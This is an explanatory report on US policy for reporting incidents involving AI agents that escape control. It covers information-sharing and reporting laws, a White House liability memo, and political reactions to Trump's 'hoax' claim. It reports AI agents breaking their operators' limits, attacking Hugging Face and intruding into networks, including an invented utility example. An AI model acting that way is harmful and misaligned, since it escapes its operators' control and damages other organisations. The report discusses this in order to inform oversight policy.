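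Companies and the public also have to trust the officials who receive the reports. Staff at the NIST centre that helped write the guidance have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This raised concerns about the centre's independence. A developer may be less open with technical experts if it thinks its admissions will reach political appointees, and the public may doubt an official assessment that suits the White House.

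### The defence of voluntary reporting

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to its speed. The agencies published detailed advice about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. California already had a law in July, but the definition its legislators had written did not cover the attack, and New York's law had yet to take effect. The agencies also expect new technical solutions to keep changing how developers carry out the practices. They can revise their guidance, labelled version 1.0, far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. This supports Scott Kupor's argument that fixed rules would soon be out of date.

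Companies have also reported some incidents without a clear legal duty to. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications, and OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. Both companies also had a self-interested reason to report, since officials or journalists might have found out anyway.

The defence is more convincing for advice on running a safe test than for reporting. A developer that adopts a better sandbox benefits directly, because it avoids an embarrassing and possibly expensive accident. But most of the harm from reporting an escape falls on the developer that reports it, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and to future victims. Google said nothing about Gemini until a newspaper called, as one would expect under that arrangement. A penalty could give developers more reason to report, though only for incidents they have noticed.

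Penalties can also make reports worse. A useful report explains which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same details. A company that fears a lawsuit may have its lawyers write the report and leave out what other developers most need to learn. Matias and Zhang think New York's law creates a related problem by giving some companies and others a reason to avoid reporting. They suggest making reports cheaper to file and setting strict standards for conflicts of interest.

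GovAI proposes testing a "safe harbor", a legal arrangement that protects those who report early and honestly from some of the consequences. If the protection is too generous, a careless developer could escape responsibility for the damage by reporting it, and victims could lose evidence they need in court. A narrower version could stop officials from using the report itself against the company but let them prove the same facts from other records. On 12 November, the task force discussed relief from legal consequences for critical infrastructure providers, who may also hesitate to report.

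## How critical industries would report AI-powered attacks

On 12 November the task force also discussed options for easing critical infrastructure providers' legal fears about reporting attacks. Reuters, relying on the spokesperson's statement, did not report what the options were or that the task force had adopted any.

Two federal laws already cover such reports. The 2015 information-sharing act protects companies that volunteer data about threats, and it was due to expire 29 days after the meeting. A 2022 law sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the deadlines depend on a rule that CISA has spent years writing.

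### Why companies keep quiet about attacks

A bank that discloses a break-in risks lawsuits, trouble with regulators, and losing customers to banks that have had no break-ins or have not disclosed them.

Banks complain most about public disclosures. Publicly traded companies must tell investors about a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. In May 2025 the American Bankers Association and other groups told the SEC that these notices were premature and confusing, and that hackers had "weaponized" the rule, as GARP, an association of risk managers, reported. The groups have an interest in lighter regulation, but their complaint is plausible, because a public notice can alert attackers while the company is still trying to remove them. A confidential report to the government avoids that problem, though the company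 may still worry about what officials will do with it.

An invented example shows how a company might weigh whether to report an attack. A local electricity company discovers that an AI agent has spent two nights in its office network. The agent got in through a retired engineer's account that nobody had closed. It tried thousands of commands and wrote new tools whenever the old ones failed. It did not reach the equipment that controls the power supply, and the company finds no sign that it copied customer data. The security staff shut it out but cannot tell who was running it. The intrusion is too small for any existing law to require a report.

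The head of security wants to tell the government how the agent got in and which internet addresses it used. The company's lawyer raises four objections:

- Customers could quote the report in a lawsuit, since it admits that the company left an old account open.
- The state regulator could open an investigation.
- The monitoring records contain employees' messages, so collecting them or handing them over might break wiretapping law.
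- Warning other power companies directly might look like improper cooperation between competitors.

A utility that has already removed an AI agent from its network would gain little from reporting it, and will probably say nothing without legal protection. Other utilities may have the same agent in their networks, and they will have to discover it themselves. If the agent escaped from a laboratory, its developer may not find out for months.

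### What the 2015 act protects

The act allows companies to monitor their own networks for security purposes and to share "cyber threat indicators" with the government and one another. An indicator is a technical fact that helps identify or describe a threat, such as an attacker's internet address, a flaw in a program or a way around a security control. Companies may also share the defensive measures they use. Before sharing an indicator, they must remove any personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

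Sharing is voluntary, and companies that follow the rules get several protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue them for the monitoring or sharing itself.
- Exchanging threat data for security purposes does not violate antitrust law.
- The government cannot release the data in response to freedom of information requests.
- Federal and state regulators cannot use the data in enforcement action against a company's lawful activities.

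Reuters reports that industry values the act because it protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping and surveillance rules. A company that shares information with the federal government generally must use a channel that CISA operates to be protected from lawsuits.

The act answers the lawyer's last two objections. The electricity company can send in the addresses and the method of entry, with its employees' messages removed, and can pass the same warning to other utilities. The first two objections are weaker but remain. The regulator cannot build a case on the indicators, but it could learn about the open account in another way. Customers could still sue over the careless security that let the agent in, because the act covers only monitoring and sharing.

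An escaped agent should fall within the act, because its definitions depend on how an attack works and do not require a human attacker. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, said he could make "a good argument" that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to add newer problems, such as distillation attacks on AI models.

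The act probably helps a utility more than an AI developer, because the address an agent attacked from is clearly a threat indicator, while a developer's account of how training made the agent willing to attack may not be. Other developers could learn more from that account than from the address.

### The act's expiry in December 2026

The act first expired in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has since kept it in force by adding short extensions to government funding bills.

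| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| End of September 2025 | The act expires as a government shutdown begins |
| November 2025 | Congress revives it for a few months |
| January 2026 | It lapses again |
| Later in 2026 | Congress renews it until the end of September |
| September 2026 | Congress extends it to 11 December |
| 8 December 2026 | The House introduces a bill with another extension |

Congress had not renewed the act by 8 December, three days before the deadline. According to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026), the House introduced a bill that day that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and also extend the act. Both chambers still had to pass it. The Senate was separately negotiating a large package of year-end legislation.

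Few politicians oppose the act itself. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal, and the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a bill to extend it through 2035. But Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long extension. Roll Call reports that he wants an amendment barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is angry that under President Biden, the agency CISA tried to influence the moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The act and the agency share an acronym, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two.

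A coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress in early November to extend the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They wanted a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Experts GAO consulted for its November report also favoured a long renewal. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) criticises GAO for passing on their advice without mentioning the lapses or the approaching deadline.

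The prospects should improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul gives up the chair. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire to succeed him. She has co-sponsored one of Peters' bills to extend the act for ten years.

The repeated deadlines seem to have done limited damage so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how companies share information, though uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or doing more. His members already shared information regularly, but the electricity company in the example has never reported anything, so its lawyer is more likely to be put off by a law that may expire within days. Constantin wrote that if the act lapsed, lawyers would be able to block the sharing of threat data.

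Protection also depends on when a company shares its data. Data shared before the act expires stays protected, but data shared during a gap is protected only if Congress backdates the renewal, as Peters proposed for the 2025 lapse. A company that discovers an agent in its network during a gap would have to share data without knowing whether Congress will backdate the renewal, or wait, even though a warning is most useful in the first few hours.

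Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State said in The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026) that the United States had "placed a bet" on voluntary sharing as the best model for collective security, and that short renewals undermined it.

### The 2022 law on mandatory reporting

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, covered companies must tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. If they pay a ransom, they must report the payment within 24 hours. CISA can demand information from a company it suspects of failing to report, and can issue a subpoena if the company does not answer.

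Nobody can sue a company for filing a required report, and regulators cannot punish the company using information they obtained only from that report. As under the 2015 act, a victim can still sue over the underlying failure using other evidence.

These duties take effect only through a final rule, in which CISA must decide who has to report and which incidents count. The agency's 2024 draft would cover every organisation in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, according to *Data Privacy Alerts*, published by the compliance software company Exterro. The draft would also cover some smaller organisations because of the work they do. CISA estimated that more than 300,000 organisations would have to comply.

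Congress set an autumn 2025 deadline for the final rule, but CISA was still holding public meetings about it in the spring of 2026. GARP reported that Todd Klessman, who used to lead the agency's work on the rule, thought such meetings were better than nothing but doubted they were the most effective way to consult companies. He now works for a trade association of financial firms. Exterro gives September 2026 as the later target, and it is unclear whether CISA met it. Until a final rule takes effect, neither the 72-hour nor the 24-hour deadline binds anyone.

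Even a finished rule might not apply to the intrusion at the electricity company. The draft covers "substantial" incidents, such as a serious loss of data, a disruption of business or a threat to the safety of equipment. The agent in the example caused none of these. If it had reached the control equipment and cut off a town's power, the company would have had to report within 72 hours, even if it didn't know who was running the agent.

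Lawmakers have a good reason for such a threshold, because CISA would struggle to find the serious cases if 300,000 organisations reported every stray login. But a small intrusion by an agent can be an early sign of a larger problem, as OpenAI's accidents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack showed. The government depends on companies to report incidents below the threshold voluntarily, so the protection they get for doing so still matters.

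### The plan to limit liability

Two days after the November meeting, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reported a more definite result than Reuters had. It said the task force had urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months so that AI companies would voluntarily disclose critical security incidents. Officials reportedly told the agencies that their existing standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

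Emergent sells software for building apps, and its article attributes the account to an unnamed administration official. The article dates the meeting to both Thursday and 14 November, which was a Saturday, and wrongly calls Scott Kupor the vice chair, a post that Emil Michael holds. On its own, it would be weak evidence that the task force had gone beyond discussion.

A White House memo of 7 December makes the main claim more credible. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that it tells agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and to encourage voluntary sharing by any lawful and necessary measures. Stan (2026), citing Bloomberg in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that agencies should propose ways to reduce the liability that comes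 with reporting. The memo has the same 12-month period, method and purpose as the advice in Emergent's article, so Emergent was probably describing an earlier stage of the same plan.

The memo applies well beyond AI companies. Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, called it a message to the owners and operators of "critical infrastructure and other sectors" (The News International, *White House sends urgent message to private sector*, 2026). The Korean news site iNews24 reports that it applies to individuals as well as companies (정, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, 2026). Infrastructure operators are therefore the main audience, and AI developers seem to qualify too. But a developer would still need an agency to accept that an escaped agent counts as a cybersecurity incident under the memo, which is easy to argue for the attack on Hugging Face and harder for the false murder tip.

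News reports differ on what the 12 months mean. Emergent describes them as a period in which agencies would limit liability, and The News International writes that the memo covers the next year. According to 정, agencies have 12 months to prepare their measures. If 정 is correct, a company that reports an attack in January 2027 may have no new protection, and its lawyer would be wise to ask the relevant agency before relying on the memo.

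The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, such as the electricity company's. If the company's federal regulators promised not to penalise anyone who reports an intrusion in good faith, the company could describe the open account frankly, and other utilities could check for the same mistake. The company would still have to close the account and improve its defences, because the memo leaves companies responsible for repairs.

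The lawyer would still have reason to hesitate. A federal agency can limit its own enforcement, but it usually cannot stop customers from suing or tell a state regulator what to do, and state regulators supervise much of the work of local electricity companies. An agency also cannot suspend the wiretapping laws. The News International calls the memo a temporary fix in case Congress fails to renew the 2015 act. The memo could replace only part of the act, because several of its protections need a statute.

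A company that knows it can avoid penalties by reporting an attack may spend less on preventing one. Agencies could instead protect only the report itself, as in the narrower safe harbour for AI developers. But this would be least useful to companies that fear they were negligent, which have the most to hide.

### CISA's absence from the task force

CISA is not among the task force's named leaders and members, although it is the agency infrastructure operators know best. It receives threat data under the 2015 act and would receive the mandatory reports under the 2022 law. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project when Trump named the task force's leaders in October.

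A month later CISA was still missing from public discussions of the task force. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security without the agency. One practical concern is that a small water company may never have dealt with the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence and may be reluctant to describe its weaknesses to either. CISA employees already advise such companies and know what a company can realistically report while trying to keep its service running.

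The White House does not seem to have explained the omission publicly. The task force has some relevant experience through Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works on security across the government. CISA helped write the October guidance on SI control incidents, so the administration has not excluded it from AI policy altogether. CISA officials may be contributing to the task force's work in private, but operators cannot tell whether they are.

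The government has other ways to reach these companies. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities. This is probably the clearinghouse that Trump had ordered the Treasury to set up in June. In December the FBI began a 90-day campaign against new methods of attack, and all 55 of its field offices are taking part, Stan reports. The electricity company could therefore call the FBI, CISA or its own regulator, but it might not know which of them would pass its warning on.

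CISA's capacity may matter as much as a seat on the task force. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency had sent fewer alerts over the past year, which he blamed on lower "staffing and dollars" for cybersecurity across the federal government. The White House has asked Congress for deep cuts to CISA's budget. Legal protection might persuade the electricity company to send its report, but other utilities would benefit only if someone at the agency had time to read it and warn them.

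## How commentators read the contrast

International Business Times UK presented the November meeting as a setback for Trump within two months of his "hoax" claim. According to its headline, he had called AI safety a hoax before his task force "confronted" rogue agents. The photograph was titled *Trump's AI 'Hoax' Claim Backfires*, and its caption contrasted his dismissal of AI dangers with the work of "his own task force".

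The site gave three versions of what Trump had dismissed: "AI safety", warnings about AI risk, and AI dangers. All three are broader than his main claim. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes a post from that day in which he applied the word "hoax" to the claim that "AI is going to take over the World". AI safety also includes routine work such as keeping a test off the internet, which someone who thinks a takeover is impossible may still want developers to do. The site's headline is also stronger than its subheading, in which Trump's advisers only "discussed" attacks by agents.

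The order of events doesn't fit well with the idea that Trump's hoax claim backfired. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months before the hoax posts. Reuters' *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that by 6 August the White House had said it was monitoring the situation, and Trump had said he was looking at controls on AI. He therefore knew about rogue agents when he wrote the posts. Officials learned of more cases afterwards, including the visa applications, but none was as serious as the July attack.

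Few commentators have compared the posts with the meeting so directly. Nearly all the other explanations date from before 12 November, so they can help explain the meeting but are not comments on it.

| Explanation | When commentators put it forward (2026 unless stated) |
|---|---|
| Oversight is still voluntary, so policy has not changed | 22 September |
| The administration is divided | 6 October |
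| Trump can reject a takeover and still police hacking | Mid-September |
| Trump is defending an AI boom that he regards as his own | 15 September |
| Ties to the technology industry explain the mild response | 6 August |
| The alarm is manufactured and regulation would help the leading companies | September, and again on 2 December |
| AI had become an electoral problem for Republicans | From 2025 to October 2026 |

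The December remarks came after the meeting, but they were about new proposals from AI companies.

### Voluntary oversight

A week after the hoax posts, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop saw no change of policy. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, describes another post, from 21 September, in which Trump dismissed the fear that "AI is going to kill us" and predicted that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He promised to be careful and wrote that the Justice Department would "rein things in if we have to". He did not explain which laws it would use or what a company would have to do before the department stepped in.

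The best evidence for this view is the June order, which left model testing largely up to the companies. Most of what the administration did after Johnson's article also fits, since the September accord, the October guidance and the December memo all rely on voluntary cooperation.

But a policy can become more demanding while remaining voluntary. Johnson also reports that events soon led the administration to make another agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers on testing models before release. That agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much more the companies agreed to do. The task force's leaders also asked for more in October, when they told companies that reporting incidents was "not optional".

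Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued for light regulation on different grounds, saying that fear of lawsuits will make companies improve their security. He told Congress that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability and that the government should not grant it. Former President Barack Obama objected in a speech at Colgate University that the government does not treat airlines, drug companies or food companies that way. His comparison works well for accidents that could be very large, since airlines face lawsuits and the government still inspects their aircraft. The December memo's request that agencies reduce the liability that comes with reporting an incident is also in slight tension with Bessent's argument.

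### A divided administration

Curi wrote in October that the task force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided" camps, with Bessent and Susie Wiles encouraging some oversight and David Sacks and Emil Michael wary of it. Her account suggests that the contrast exists because Trump speaks for the camp wary of oversight, while officials in the other camp do the work he won't do.

The May dispute over the executive order supports this reading, because officials had prepared a text that Trump then refused to sign. The task force fits it less well. Trump announced the task force, chose its leaders and receives its reports, so his officials can hardly be pursuing it behind his back. Michael, one of the sceptics, also runs the work on incident reporting. If the supporters of oversight were bypassing the President, they would probably have given that job to someone who shared their view.

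Scott Kupor's denial of any split is only weak evidence against the explanation. The divisions better explain why the government asks so little of companies than why it asks anything of them.

### Rejecting a takeover while policing hackers

The explanation most favourable to the White House is that Trump has been consistent. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made this case in mid-September, a few days before Trump announced the task force. He argued that Trump was only telling people "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news channel MS NOW. Trump could believe that and still want AI agents kept out of other companies' servers.

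Several of Trump's statements support the Speaker. On 13 September, the day before the hoax posts, Trump told reporters in Ireland, "We can put guardrails", but complained that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that he acknowledged some regulation might be needed but specified none. On the day of the posts, Salon cited the Speaker's statement that a White House meeting with AI executives was reportedly being planned. Trump and the executives signed the accord 15 days later. In the 19 September post that Earle quotes, Trump repeated the hoax claim and promised to look for wrongdoing.

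This explanation fits the dates better than the idea that his claim backfired, because Trump had already been combining denial with some oversight for two months when the task force met in November.

However, the Speaker made the warnings sound easier to dismiss than they were. According to Raw Story, a senior Anthropic researcher had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at roughly 10%. Someone who gives those odds expects humanity to survive but thinks the risk is far too high, so telling people that they won't all be dead in ten years does not address the concern.

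A takeover is also easier to distinguish from ordinary hacking than from an agent's escape. If a criminal uses AI to rob a bank, the AI does what the criminal wants, so the crime is little evidence about whether people can control AI. The takeover warnings are about control, and an agent breaking its operator's limits is at least some evidence about that. The White House could answer, as some security experts do, that the escapes were engineering faults, but the Speaker did not make that argument.

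The explanation also doesn't account for everything Trump wrote. The day after his remarks in Ireland, he wrote that AI needed no guardrails except a strong president. Taken literally, that would rule out the outside auditors in the accord he signed two weeks later.

### Trump's grievances and the AI boom

Basu looks for the explanation in Trump's view of himself. He notes that Trump has also called the Epstein files and the affordability crisis hoaxes, so the word had a political meaning for his followers long before he applied it to AI. Basu thinks AI suits Trump's instincts almost perfectly because it offers him a race with China that America is winning, enormous construction projects, a booming stock market and technology leaders who compete for his attention. The safety warnings add a group of experts telling him no. Basu concludes that Trump now sees the AI boom as "*his* boom" and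 the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

Much in the posts supports this, including the comparison with his impeachments. On 19 September he said the "crazed Data Center attack" was an effort "going straight at AI", and vowed that as President he would not let it happen.

Basu was explaining the posts in an article published on 15 September, four days before Trump announced the task force. The task force and Trump's decision to invite Dario Amodei to the White House are harder to explain as acts of grievance. But a president who regards the AI boom as his own would also have a strong reason to prevent an accident that might end it. Trump's promise to "cherish" the industry and "watch over it" fits that motive.

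This kind of explanation fits almost any outcome. If Trump had ignored the escaped agents, commentators could have said he was protecting his AI boom from bad publicity, and if he polices them, they can say he is protecting it from disaster. The explanation may still describe his feelings accurately, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are true, since someone can reject a claim out of wounded pride and still be right.

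### Money and access

In early August, more than a month before Trump used the word "hoax", some critics said his administration had done so little about the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents because of his ties to the technology industry. Reuters found that Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters gave the same explanation.

Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump and a conservative media star, complained of "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff" in the White House and the national security agencies. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, thought Trump had been absent because he believed the billionaires who own AI companies were on his side. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, accused Trump of being "too busy cashing in" to protect jobs or national security.

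Technology companies and their executives have given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with him. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave the committee $25 million in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders have given $12 million since Trump's second inauguration. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump win in 2024.

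But these donors did not all want the same thing. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and so did Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI with Brockman. Trump responded by calling the warnings a hoax. He would have been more sympathetic if he had simply been doing what his largest donors in the industry wanted. Other donors had more to lose from a slowdown. Stephen Schwarzman, for example, gave at least $5 million, and his company, Blackstone, invests in the infrastructure that AI runs on.

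The AI industry's influence on the administration is uneven. Reuters notes that the administration's relationship with Anthropic, one of the leading companies, broke down after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The industry's access to Trump is better evidence of its influence than its donations are. Sacks and other industry figures called Trump before he cancelled the May signing, and Mark Zuckerberg drafted the September accord. Both cases suggest that the industry helped decide how little the government would demand. They do not explain why the task force later planned a reporting system that companies may find embarrassing.

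### Sacks's charge of a manufactured panic

Sacks, in turn, accuses the leading AI companies and their allies of stirring up the alarm, and says the companies want regulation because they would benefit from it. Basu reports that he attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also linked the alarm to competition from open-source AI, models that anyone can download and run.

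Sacks has made at least three claims, some stronger than others. One is that the September alarm was staged. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also said that Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that favour government controls. Coxon said he had acted on his own, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). Even if Coxon had planned his departure with such a group, that would show only that he wanted publicity, since people often coordinate announcements that are true. More than 1,000 AI researchers had also signed a statement in favour of a coordinated slowdown, which a single staged resignation would not explain.

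Sacks also claims that companies can slow down whenever they like, without Washington's permission, an argument that Bolt (2026) reports approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. This is correct for a single company, and Anthropic did commit itself to outside evaluators without waiting for a law. The argument is therefore a fair test of any one company's sincerity. But it does not deal well with the problem of coordination, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together would need the antitrust waiver Amodei requested.

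The best-supported claim is that regulation would entrench the leading companies. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in their Axios column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Amodei's proposals included compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the column, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry steers regulation to serve itself.

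Others share that suspicion. In *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), Political Wire quotes the column and wonders whether the companies just want to cement their position and block new competitors. In *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, published in September on the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) complained that AI companies were funding the push for their own regulation. His complaint is also a problem for Trump, because the September accord relies on auditors the companies hire.

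Whether Amodei's rules would entrench the leading companies depends on the details. A company with large revenues can afford audits more easily than a start-up, so equal requirements would favour Anthropic. If the 60-to-90-day wait applied only to the strongest models, it would affect the leaders most, and their rivals could use the time to catch up. Sacks's objection is a better reason to examine where the thresholds lie than to reject every rule.

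Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe. He therefore trusts the companies to control the danger, even though he doubts their motives when they describe it. *'I'm not buying it'* (Raw Story, 2026) reports a similar combination among Republicans in Congress, some of whom dismiss the warnings as a money grab and seem to trust the technology but not the largest companies that make it.

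Sacks may also have a formal way to influence the task force. Johnson identifies him as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which the task force commissioned to report on AI risk. If Sacks still holds that post, he will help decide how seriously the council takes the alarm about AI, which he considers a panic.

### Republican critics

Many of Trump's critics on AI come from his own party. Raw Story reported that, after the hoax posts, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW they took the risks seriously. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax," and advised anyone telling Trump otherwise to look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who usually stays close to Trump, did not consider the concerns a hoax either.

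These Republicans' concerns vary. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana raised "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and stop working for people. That is close to the takeover Trump denies. Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey made the more modest point that lawmakers should not be "cavalier".

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone further than most, introducing a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, to create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that, the day after the hoax posts, the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (Raw Story, 2026), which summarises a Politico article, says that by early October Hawley's "populist push"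 was exposing a split in his party.

Opposition outside Congress began earlier. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) reported that by June Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 2021, was already one of the most prominent conservative voices in the dispute. She later accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House". Bannon opposes large government agencies on principle but told Reuters that AI needed at least a "rudimentary framework" of regulation. He and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, agreed that Washington was moving too slowly (Barrett, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*).

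A dozen lawmakers are a small share of the Republicans in Congress, and those who dismissed the warnings as a money grab are Republicans too. MS NOW found that Republicans were struggling to define their position on AI. But critics such as Tillis, Kennedy and Bannon make it harder to believe Trump's claim that Democrats were behind the alarm.

### The midterm elections

Given this disagreement within the party, Trump may have created the task force to reassure voters before the elections of 3 November. The year before the midterms, Raw Story's *GOP worried by 'growing pressure' of one hot-topic issue dominating Trump admin* had already cited Brad Littlejohn, a policy adviser at the right-wing think tank American Compass, who expected a backlash against AI to help Democratic candidates. By September 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com, voters of both parties were worried about the data centres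 that companies were building in small towns.

In the week of the hoax posts, some Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the House's recess until it had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The House instead left early and was not due back until after the elections. That week it passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centres, but the bill did not address escaped agents.

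Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator from North Dakota, called Trump's stance on AI "the least popular position in America". Raw Story published his remark on 18 September, and Trump announced the task force the next day. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, lawmakers and people at the White House saw the AI industry's leaders as a "monumental political liability". Kupor told Curi that the task force had to show Americans that AI was good and that the government took their "anxieties" seriously.

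None of these people said that Trump created the task force to win votes, though the timing is suggestive. Cramer gave a politician's impression, which is weaker evidence than a poll. Trump also posted his hoax claims only seven weeks before the elections, when a president mainly worried about votes would have had good reason to avoid a position his own senators considered so unpopular.

The task force also did much of its work too late to influence the elections. Its November meeting came nine days after the vote, and it has until about February to finish. Its subject was not an obvious way to win votes either, since a system for reporting escaped agents would not help voters worried about electricity bills.

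Electoral pressure could have continued after the vote. Democrats won control of the Senate and can bring forward their own AI bills from January, so the administration may want to show that voluntary measures work before Congress considers compulsory ones. That would explain why the task force's work continued in November and December, but so would the October disclosures about Anthropic's models, which gave officials a reason to act regardless of what voters thought.
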